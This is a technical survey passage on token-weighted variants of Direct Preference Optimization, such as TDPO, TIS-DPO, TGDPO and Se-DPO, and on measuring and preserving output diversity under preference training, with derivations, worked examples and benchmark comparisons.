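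Direct evidence on whether DPO assigns credit to the right tokens is mixed. *From r to Q* alters a summary to mention a more senior position and a higher salary. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model stood out at both errors and were similar elsewhere. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows a pair in which DPO's scores were nearly uniform. The scores were lower for some wrong tokens, such as the number 13, but did not reflect subtler differences. Each is a single example, and the second comes from a paper that proposes a rival method.

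Zhong and colleagues provide indirect evidence by using the log-ratios of a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B as per-token rewards for PPO, along with a small reward model that scores the whole response. The length-controlled win rate was 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for PPO with an ordinary reward model and 17.4% for DPO. The per-token rewards probably carry useful information, but the comparison changes both what the reward measures and when the policy receives it.

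### The tokens that DPO changes most

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured how DPO changes the probabilities of individual tokens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and averaged the log-ratio of each token in its vocabulary over the validation set. Token probabilities generally fell, but a small share of tokens changed far more than the rest, and this share grew as $\beta$ got smaller. Some averages reached −10, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Im and colleagues found a similar concentration within single responses.

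Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-text token, which ends an answer, fell most in probability. A small change in this token's probability can greatly change the length of answers. A model that stops after each sentence with a probability of 0.2 writes five sentences on average, and halving the probability doubles that to ten. With $\beta = 0.01$, the setting with the best win rate, the trained model's answers were about 75% longer than before DPO.

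Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a KL penalty on whole responses does not prevent extreme changes to individual tokens. This supports controlling the divergence token by token. It also suggests that any method that gives more weight to tokens with large log-ratios may train the model more strongly on response length.

### TDPO: a penalty at every token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, propose TDPO, which starts from an objective for a single token. Let $Q(s,z)$ be the expected total reward from context $s$ onwards if the next token is $z$ and the reference model writes the rest. The advantage $A(s,z)$ is $Q(s,z)$ minus its average over the reference model's choices of next token. At every context, the policy should maximise

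$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A(s,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The solution has the same form as DPO's, with one normalising term for each context:

$$\pi^*(z\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,z)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$. DPO could cancel $Z(x)$ because both responses share the prompt. Here the contexts differ as soon as the responses do, so the $Z$ terms of one response don't match those of the other. They cancel within each position instead. Subtracting the average of $Q$ over the reference model's choices removes $\beta\log Z(s)$ and leaves

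$$A(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The last step is to sum the advantages over each response. The sum equals the response's total reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the Bradley-Terry model applies to the difference. Write $D(y)$ for the KL term added up over the contexts along response $y$. The loss for the first version, TDPO₁, is

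$$-\log\sigma(u-\delta),\qquad \delta=\beta D(y_l)-\beta D(y_w)$$

where $u$ is the ordinary margin. If $D$ is 0.3 along the preferred response and 0.8 along the rejected one, $\delta$ is 0.05. The worked pair's margin then falls from 0.161 to 0.111, and its weight rises from 0.460 to 0.472.

Zeng and colleagues observed that under DPO the divergence grows faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones. TDPO₁ counters this, but it can narrow the difference either by lowering the divergence along the rejected response or by raising it along the preferred one. TDPO₂ uses a stop-gradient to hold $D(y_w)$ constant during each update, so it can narrow the difference only by lowering the divergence along the rejected response. It also scales $\delta$ by a coefficient $\alpha$, which Zeng and colleagues set to 0.5 after finding that larger values made it hard to improve the reward. With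 these changes, the loss no longer follows exactly from the derivation.

Despite its name, TDPO gives every token's log-ratio the same weight. It controls how far the policy drifts at each position but doesn't identify the tokens that decided the preference. Its extra term depends on the choice of objective. Zhong and colleagues assume the optimal policy generates the rest of the response and recover plain DPO, whereas Zeng and colleagues get the extra term by assuming the reference model generates it. Both derivations are exact, so treating tokens as separate decisions doesn't by itself show that DPO lacks a term.

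In Zeng and colleagues' test with Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic HH data, TDPO₂ scored 67.3% on a measure of accuracy against the preferred responses, compared with 60.1% for TDPO₁ and 59.4% for DPO. Its outputs were also more varied. Later comparisons found little difference in quality. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested TDPO in four settings with instruction-tuned models, and in each it scored within 1.0 point of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and within 0.6 on Arena-Hard. Zhong and colleagues found that TDPO had a better length-controlled win rate than DPO (20.1% against 17.4%) but a worse Arena-Hard score (12.3% against 13.8%). TDPO was only a baseline in both papers and may have had less tuning than in the original paper.

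### TIS-DPO: weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, do weight the tokens. They imagine ideal data in which every token of a preferred response has the same expected reward, and likewise for rejected responses at a lower level. DPO's equal treatment would suit such data. Real data are different, so they use importance sampling, a technique that reweights samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. In the resulting loss, each token's log-ratio has the weight

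$$w_t=\exp\!\left(\mu\cdot\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t\mid s_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

The model $\pi^+$ is more likely to produce good tokens and $\pi^-$ bad ones, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities estimates the token's reward. The clamp limits extreme estimates. Because $\mu$ is 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones, good tokens get more weight in preferred responses and less in rejected ones. The loss also has a weighted KL term like TDPO's.

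Liu, Bai and colleagues obtain the two models in three ways. They prompt one model to be harmless or harmful, fine-tune one copy on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones, or run DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers, and GPT-4 compared them with DPO's.

| Training | Safe answers, SafeRLHF | Win rate against DPO | Safe answers, Anthropic HH | Win rate against DPO |
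|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | – | 56.7 | – |
| TDPO | 75.9 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 51.1 |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 52.4 |
| TIS-DPO, SFT | 89.6 | 66.7 | 81.4 | 69.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO | 96.7 | 79.3 | 92.6 | 83.8 |

Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, and helpfulness stayed level or improved slightly. Apart from win rates, the paper gives TDPO and the prompt-based version identical scores on all eight measures, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. Prompting worked better when the model had also generated the training responses, with 68.3% safe answers compared with 49.8% for DPO.

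These are the largest gains of any token-level method here, but the experiments don't show that they come from finding the right tokens. Setting all the weights to 1 gave 74.9% safe answers, about the same as DPO, and random weights gave 21%. The random weights lay between −0.5 and 1.5, the limits of the clamp. If they were spread evenly, about a quarter of the tokens had negative weights, and training pushed those tokens the wrong way. The drop to 21% would then be unsurprising even if the estimated weights didn't identify the right tokens.

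The formula also allows larger weights on preferred responses (0.61 to 4.48) than on rejected ones (0.22 to 1.65). During training on summaries, the preferred response's weighted reward rose under TIS-DPO, whereas it fell under DPO. Extra weight on the whole preferred response can have the same effect. Shuffling the estimated weights among the tokens of each response would be a much better control than random weights, because it would keep each response's total weight but remove the information about position.

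### TGDPO: weights from a finished DPO model

Zhu and colleagues allow any outside source of token-level rewards in TGDPO. Most of their experiments use a model that has already been through DPO. With $\hat r_t$ for $\beta$ times that model's log-ratio on a token, the weights are

$$c_t=1+\alpha\hat r_t\ \text{ in the preferred response},\qquad c_t=1-\alpha\hat r_t\ \text{ in the rejected one}$$

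A token that the finished model disfavours gets less weight in the preferred response and more in the rejected one. The weights stay fixed while a new policy trains.

Each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst. Across four settings with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, TGDPO's raw win rate was 1.7 to 6.2 points above DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.3 points above it on Arena-Hard. TGDPO also tolerated longer training. After training until the loss stopped falling, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with TGDPO, 30.7% with DPO and 4.6% with SimPO.

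These differences are hard to explain from the printed formula. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a token in the preferred response with a log-ratio of 0.60 gets a weight of 1.03. A log-ratio of −10 gives a weight of 0.5, or 0.95 if $\beta = 0.01$. Most weights would therefore be very close to 1, and the loss would be almost the same as DPO's. Some other difference in the training settings or the code may have contributed.

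Zhu and colleagues also compared token rewards from two DPO models, one with $\beta = 0.1$ and the other with $\beta = 0.01$. The second model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (41.7% against 34.8%), yet TGDPO did almost equally well with rewards from either (43.9% and 42.8%). They describe this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the token rewards matter little. A separate experiment, which started from an SFT model, suggests that the rewards do matter. TGDPO scored 26.9% with rewards from a SimPO model and 12.8% with rewards from a DPO model, while SimPO itself scored 16.4%. SimPO's $\beta$ is much larger, so the scale of the rewards may matter more than their accuracy.

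### Se-DPO: weights that change during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, object to weights that stay fixed. They followed the log-ratios through a DPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the tokens with the largest ones early in training overlapped by only 56% with those at the end. Their method therefore recomputes the weights, which they call credits, at every step:

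1. For the first 4% of training, use plain DPO, because the log-ratios are still close to zero.
2. After that, take the absolute size of each token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution at that position. High entropy means that the reference model is uncertain.
3. Feed both numbers to a small neural network, which outputs a credit. Divide the credits by their average over the response, so that the total matches DPO's.
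4. Multiply each token's implicit reward by its credit, and use the resulting loss to update both the policy and the small network.

The two inputs come from a calculation about noise. Suppose each implicit reward equals a true reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The credits that minimise the variance of the weighted sum, with $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$ held fixed, satisfy

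$$c_t\;\propto\;\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

If two tokens have equally large rewards and one is four times as noisy, the noisier one gets a quarter as much credit. Zhao and colleagues use the current implicit reward in place of the true one, and entropy in place of the noise. Entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's implicit reward varied between checkpoints.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on its own responses:

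| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.2 | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| SimPO | 41.2 | 37.0 | 28.1 | 7.8 |
| TGDPO | 40.1 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 47.4 | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 remains after correcting for length, even though its answers were about 21% longer than DPO's. But its MT-Bench score is a full point below the 7.9 the model scored before preference training. With pairs from another judge, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing and role-play but only 3.9 to 4.6 on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The three baselines' raw win rates, Arena-Hard scores and MT-Bench scores are identical to those in Zhu and colleagues' paper, so Zhao and colleagues probably did not rerun the baselines.

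The timing of the switch to weighted training also matters. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Se-DPO scored 28.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 23.2% for DPO. Using the credits from the start of training gave 22.1%, and waiting until 20% of the way through gave 22.8%. Freezing the credits at the end of the first stage gave 23.8%. In this experiment, updating the credits helped only when weighted training began at the right point.

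### When the normalising terms cancel

Zhao and colleagues present their credits as a separate KL strength $\beta_t$ at each position. Optimising each position by itself gives

$$r_t=\beta_t\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\beta_t\log Z_t$$

The two responses pass through different contexts, so their $Z_t$ terms differ and don't cancel in the margin. Se-DPO leaves them out, so its loss is an approximation, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

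A varying KL strength doesn't always cause this problem. If the objective counts future rewards and penalties, the identity behind the per-token reading of DPO still holds with $\beta_t$ in place of $\beta$. The values cancel in pairs again, and the weighted sum of log-ratios equals the total reward minus $V(x)$. This requires the strength to depend only on the prompt and the preceding tokens. None of the three weighting methods meets this condition:

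| Method | Source of the weights | What else the weight depends on |
|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Two contrasting models | The token itself and whether its response is preferred |
| TGDPO | A finished DPO model | The token itself and whether its response is preferred |
| Se-DPO | The policy's log-ratios and the reference model's entropy | The token itself, the rest of the response and the current policy |

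TIS-DPO tries to remove the normalising terms by subtracting an average at each position, as TDPO does. This is exact only if every possible token at a position has the same weight. Leaving out the resulting KL term lowered the share of safe answers only from 96.7% to 95.3%.

Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that the terms can be dropped. Together the terms add a constant to the margin, and since $\sigma$ is increasing, whatever raises $\sigma(\text{margin})$ also raises $\sigma(\text{margin}+\text{constant})$. This is correct for one pair with one label, but training averages over many pairs with different constants, and dropping them can change the optimum of that average. In the earlier example with 80% agreement among annotators, the best value of $\text{margin}+\text{constant}$ is 1.39, so with a constant of 1 the margin should be 0.39. If the constant is dropped, the best margin becomes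 1.39.

The derivation of Se-DPO has a further problem. In the formula above, $\beta_t$ multiplies a token's log-ratio, so a larger weight means a stronger penalty. Zhao and colleagues define credit as $\beta/\beta_t$ and describe a high-credit token as freer to move away from the reference model. A larger weight pushes the token harder in a short training run but allows a smaller change at the optimum, as a larger $\beta$ does in plain DPO. The algorithm runs as they describe it, but the theory of KL strengths doesn't justify it.

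### Weights from other sources

Other methods compute the weights without log-ratios. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) uses optimal transport to match the tokens of the two responses, and the matches determine the weights. According to *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), the matching minimizes the total distance between the hidden states of matched tokens.

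The method also addresses the length bias that arises because DPO gives a longer response more total weight. If a token's weight is the amount that the matching assigns to it, both responses have the same total weight, because each amount assigned in one response is matched by an equal amount in the other. However, similarity between tokens doesn't measure their importance. "Canberra" and "Sydney" may have very similar hidden states even though the difference between them decides the preference.

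The attention paper uses a language model as a judge to compare the two responses. Each response token's weight is the amount of attention the model gives it when producing the verdict. These weights depend on the comparison and not on the policy's training so far, so they can't simply reflect what the policy has already learned. They can still reflect the judge's biases, and a model may attend to a token for reasons unrelated to its verdict.

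### Whether the weights find the fault

Weights that come from log-ratios can reinforce a mistake. Suppose DPO has given the −0.85 in the example to the full stop and the −0.05 to "Sydney". A method that gives a weight of 2 to the log-ratio larger in magnitude and 0.5 to the other then pushes the full stop down four times as hard as the wrong city. In TGDPO this happens once, because the finished DPO model doesn't change. In Se-DPO the next step starts from the larger log-ratio and can increase the credit again. Since the small network learns from the same loss, it can also lower that loss by moving credit to tokens with large log-ratios, without improving the policy.

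Another weakness of Se-DPO is that it ignores the sign of the log-ratio. A preferred response may contain a wrong word that the policy has learned to avoid, with a log-ratio of −0.85. Se-DPO tends to give this word more credit because the log-ratio is large in magnitude. Since the word is in the preferred response, the extra credit raises its probability. TIS-DPO and TGDPO give such a word less weight than its neighbours.

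Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that observed such errors, in which DPO's implicit reward gave disproportionate importance to punctuation and line breaks. They suspect that this reflects an early stage of training, since the ranking of tokens stabilizes later. But a stable ranking can still favor the wrong tokens. In their own examples, variable names in code got more credit than comment markers, and line breaks sometimes got a lot of credit in poems, where they matter.

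The other checks are just as informal. Liu, Bai and colleagues print the weights for one prompt, about using hacked customer data for marketing. Words about safety had high weights in the preferred answer and words promoting harm had high weights in the rejected one, with some noise. They leave the use of human annotations to future work. None of the main experiments on TIS-DPO, TGDPO or Se-DPO compares the weights with the words a person would mark as the fault. Higher benchmark scores can't show whether the weights fall on the right words, because these methods also change the balance between the two responses and the effective size of the updates.

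A direct test would not need many annotators. Researchers could scale up the altered-summary example in *From r to Q* by taking several hundred correct responses, changing one fact in each and recording its position. SAPO's rewritten segments could serve the same purpose. The test should compare how often the changed words get the highest weight with how often a simple rule finds them, such as choosing the token with the lowest probability under the reference model. It should include errors that depend on context, such as a plausible but wrong number, because an odd word is easy to find without any knowledge of preferences.

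In a mathematical solution, the first wrong step is a natural place to assign credit. Liu, Bai and colleagues mention earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 marked the key steps. These labels cost more than log-ratios, but a developer can check a sample of them by hand before training.

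## Measuring and protecting the diversity of outputs

Preference training tends to make a model's answers more alike. This is a problem for a person who wants ten different story ideas, and sampling a hundred solutions to a hard problem helps little if they all make the same mistake. Diversity within a prompt is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. Diversity across prompts is how much answers to different prompts differ, beyond what the prompts require.

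A model's outputs can be diverse in one respect but not in another. For example, it might write a new plot each time it is given the same title, but name the hero Elias in every story. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced a habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
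|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | Averages the model's uncertainty about the next token | Whether different wordings have different meanings |
| Distinct phrases | Counts the different word sequences in a set of answers | Paraphrase and nonsense, which both raise the count |
| Embedding distance | Averages the distance between vectors that represent the answers' meanings | Whether the answers are any good |
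| Vendi score | Estimates the effective number of dissimilar answers from their similarities | The same things as the embeddings it uses |
| Distinct correct answers | Counts correct answers that differ in method or meaning | How evenly the model spreads its answers among them |

Suppose 16 correct answers use two unrelated methods. If each method appears eight times, the Vendi score is 2 and the average distance is 0.53. If one method appears 15 times and the other once, the score falls to 1.26 and the average distance to 0.125, but the number of distinct methods is still two.

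The measures can also move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a reasoning version of Olmo 3 with its base model on creative writing. The reasoning model's wording was more varied, with the score for distinct phrases rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

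Entropy is hard to compare between models. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that the same increase in entropy per token came with almost three times as large an increase in semantic diversity after fine-tuning as before it. Counts of distinct answers depend on the rule for deciding whether two answers are the same. In Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026), all ten sampled answers fell into a single cluster for 40% of TruthfulQA questions when answers were clustered by shared word pairs, and for 79% when they were clustered by embeddings.

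### Sharpening at DPO's optimum

DPO's optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose two answers have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first has a reward higher by 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means that annotators prefer the first answer only 52.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of 1.5 to 1 grow by a factor of $e$, and the first answer's share rises to 0.80. With $\beta = 0.05$, they grow by a factor of $e^2$, and the share rises to 0.92.

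Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the same result in terms of votes. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefers $y$ to the only alternative, the optimum is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally likely before training and 80% of annotators prefer one of them, the preference odds are 4 to 1. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises those odds to the tenth power, so the model favors the majority's answer over the minority's by about a million to one.

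The optimum does not always reduce variety. With equal rewards, the two answers keep their shares of 0.6 and 0.4. If the less likely answer has the reward advantage of 0.1, its share rises from 0.4 to 0.64 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the split remains almost as even as before. Variety falls when reward gaps are large compared with $\beta$, or when the higher rewards go to the answers the model already produces most often.

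### Labels that favour familiar text

Annotators may reward familiar text for its familiarity, a tendency that researchers call typicality bias. It is a fault in the labels, so it is distinct from the sharpening that DPO applies to any preference. Suppose the labels reflect true quality $r$ plus a bonus of $b\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for text that the reference model finds likely. The optimum becomes

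$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+b/\beta}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the two answers are equally good and $b$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the first answer's share rises from 0.6 to 0.69. Annotators would need to prefer it only 51% of the time for this to happen. Without the bias, the shares would not change.

Replacing people with a model judge may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites studies in which model judges preferred text they could easily predict, and in which a judge of creative writing preferred a typical AI style. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model prefers predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

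A developer can check for typicality bias before training. Among pairs that an independent rater considers equally good, the preferred response should have the higher average log-probability under the base model about half the time. If it does so much more often, the labels favour familiar text, and raising $\beta$ would weaken the effect without removing it.

### Which stage removes the most variety

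Karouzos and colleagues measured 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after each stage of training, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think models reason before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The table gives the change in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
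| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Two teacher models wrote the Think data, while the Instruct data came from more varied sources, so DPO had more variety to remove from Instruct. DPO slightly raised Think's diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the SFT data, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model and the two models were also trained on different preference pairs.

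Turning off Think's reasoning at inference restored almost none of its answers' diversity, so the reasoning format was not the main cause of the loss. Models trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but their GSM8K accuracy was 50% to 61%, compared with 93% for Think.

DPO was the main cause of lost diversity in the models that Liu examined. In Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, SFT lowered entropy per token from 1.175 to 1.055 nats, and DPO lowered it further to 0.776. The share of questions with only one cluster of answers rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. In a Tülu 3 model that had also been through DPO, the share was only 0.5%. The stage that reduces diversity most therefore depends on the training recipe, and a developer who measures diversity only before and after DPO could miss a larger loss during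 SFT.

The choice of loss also affects diversity, though the data can have a larger effect. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT, 0.41 after KTO, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudolabelling, in which a model supplies the training answers for the new kind of text, all four methods scored 0.07 or 0.08.

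### Repeated rounds on the model's own responses

Sharpening accumulates when each round uses the latest policy as its reference. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, three rounds, each trained to its optimum, raise the first answer's share from 0.60 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that errors accumulate in the same way, because a policy distorted by noisy labels becomes the reference for the next round.

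*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether traits such as misanthropy grow over repeated cycles of DPO. Two of the four traits grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model, but the traits mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The text stayed fairly coherent under DPO, but the sentences became much shorter.

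*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO on a model that reconstructs text from another model's internal activations. The trained model's outputs for different inputs stayed distinct, but repetition within each output increased. Each input in this task has its own correct answer, which probably helps keep the outputs distinct, so outputs may become more alike in open-ended writing. Developers who run several rounds should measure repetition within each answer as well as similarity between answers.

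### Other divergences

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, proposed f-DPO, which replaces DPO's KL penalty with another divergence, as SquaredPO later did to resist displacement. DPO's usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses and does little to stop the policy from dropping answers that the reference model sometimes gives. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalises dropping any of them. Its loss is

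$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{t_l}-\frac{\beta}{t_w}\right)$$

where $t$ is again the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's.

In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, the first answer's optimal probability is 0.77 under forward KL, slightly less than the 0.80 under reverse KL. The difference grows with the reward gap. If the gap is 1 instead of 0.1, the second answer has a probability of 3.8% under forward KL and only 0.003% under reverse KL.

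Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic HH data and sampled 25 answers per prompt. The Jensen-Shannon and α-divergences are compromises between forward and reverse KL.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct two-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (plain DPO) | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
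| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL raised the share of distinct phrases by 39% but lowered accuracy by 13 points. Jensen-Shannon lowered accuracy by almost nothing but added little diversity. Part of forward KL's extra diversity may come from the model learning less. If the preferred response's probability doesn't change, forward KL at $\beta = 0.1$ reaches a margin of 2.2 when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 3, while plain DPO needs it to fall by 22. A fairer test would compare forward KL with DPO runs that use a larger $\beta$ or stop earlier.

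### TDPO's results on diversity

The forward KL term that TDPO adds at every token may also protect diversity. On the Anthropic HH data, Zeng and colleagues found that TDPO₂ was more accurate than DPO and had higher entropy (4.92 versus 3.20). f-DPO with forward KL had an entropy of 4.71, but its accuracy was only 54.7%. On film reviews, both versions of TDPO also got higher reward than DPO at the same distance from the reference model.

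TDPO₂'s accuracy gain is doubtful because Wang and colleagues got 67.2% from plain DPO with the same data and base model, about the same as TDPO₂'s 67.3%. Their results can't be used to check the entropy gain in the same way because the two papers report entropy on different scales, with 12.25 for plain DPO in one and 3.20 in the other.

### Separating entropy from the pull towards the reference

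The KL penalty rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses, and also for choosing responses that the reference model finds likely. Slocum and colleagues give each effect its own coefficient. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's responses. Setting $\alpha=\beta$ restores the ordinary objective. The optimum and the corresponding loss are

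$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha},\qquad -\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the first answer in the example gets probability 0.67 instead of 0.80. In general, the optimum raises each response's probability under DPO to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to one. This resembles sampling at a higher temperature, but it keeps the ranking of responses because it acts on whole responses. Ordinary temperature sampling flattens the distribution at each token, which can reorder whole responses and soon produces gibberish.

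Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the Anthropic HH data and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Quality eventually fell as diversity increased, but their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations. It beat every other sampling method they tried in six of them.

A second experiment gave models 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the new method solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. With 84 attempts, it matched DPO's result from 128. On easy and medium problems, plain DPO did best, because concentrating on the most likely answer helps when that answer is usually right. Each test used only 200 problems, and only some of them were hard.

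The loss handles pairs of unequal length poorly. DPO's margin is zero for every pair at the start of training, but the corresponding quantity here is $\alpha-\beta$ times the difference between the two total log-probabilities. In the earlier example of a 200-token preferred response and a 50-token rejected one, the reference totals are −104 and −39. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this quantity starts at −6.5, which gives the pair almost the maximum weight. Meng and colleagues found that a loss based on total log-probabilities led to long, repetitive answers, so anyone who raises $\alpha$ should watch response length.

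### Preferring rare but good responses

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO loss alone and change which responses form a pair. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to a prompt from the model and score them with a reward model.
2. Put responses near the top of the reward range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A threshold $\rho$ sets how much of the range each group covers.
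3. Take the most unusual response in the top group as preferred and the most ordinary one in the bottom group as rejected.

DivPO can count a response as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare among the samples, or if a judge model selects it. The threshold $\rho$ is a share of the reward range, so if rewards run from 0.10 to 0.20 and $\rho$ is 30%, the preferred response must score at least 0.17 and the rejected one at most 0.13. With $\rho = 0$, DivPO pairs the best response with the worst, as is usual.

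In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to generate a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON. Diversity is the number of unique values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

| Training | Diversity | Reward score | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 0.142 | 99.3% |
| DivPO, by word frequency | 45.0% | 0.139 | 98.7% |
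| Online DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

Online DPO lost far more diversity than offline DPO, as expected when a policy trains on its own increasingly narrow outputs. Online DivPO avoided this loss without reducing reward. The 45.6% gain reported in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between the two online methods. By this measure, online DivPO was more than six times as diverse as online DPO. Most pairs in this task contrasted two valid outputs of equal reward, so the training signal depended almost entirely on rarity.

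When the task was to list five keywords for a story title, DivPO with $\rho = 30\%$ was 74.6% more diverse than DPO and scored 6.4% lower on reward. The original model, which DivPO had not trained, then wrote full stories from the keywords, so these stories test the variety of the keywords. The stories from DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's and scored 2% lower on reward. At $\rho = 50\%$, they had 30% more distinct words and scored 7% lower.

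DivPO relies heavily on its reward model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that improbable text is often defective, so the most unusual response in the top group may have faults the reward model missed. Reading a sample of the preferred responses before training would show how often this happens.

### Counting only acceptable answers

Some of the variety that training removes is error. For example, a base model might give ten different wrong answers to the same sum, and losing that variety is desirable.

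In the DivPO results, the untrained model produced about 4,550 valid outputs in 10,000 attempts, with an average of roughly 1,100 unique values per attribute. DPO produced 9,925 valid outputs and about 2,000 unique values per attribute. DPO therefore lowered the reported diversity, but a user with a fixed number of attempts would get almost twice as many usable values from it.

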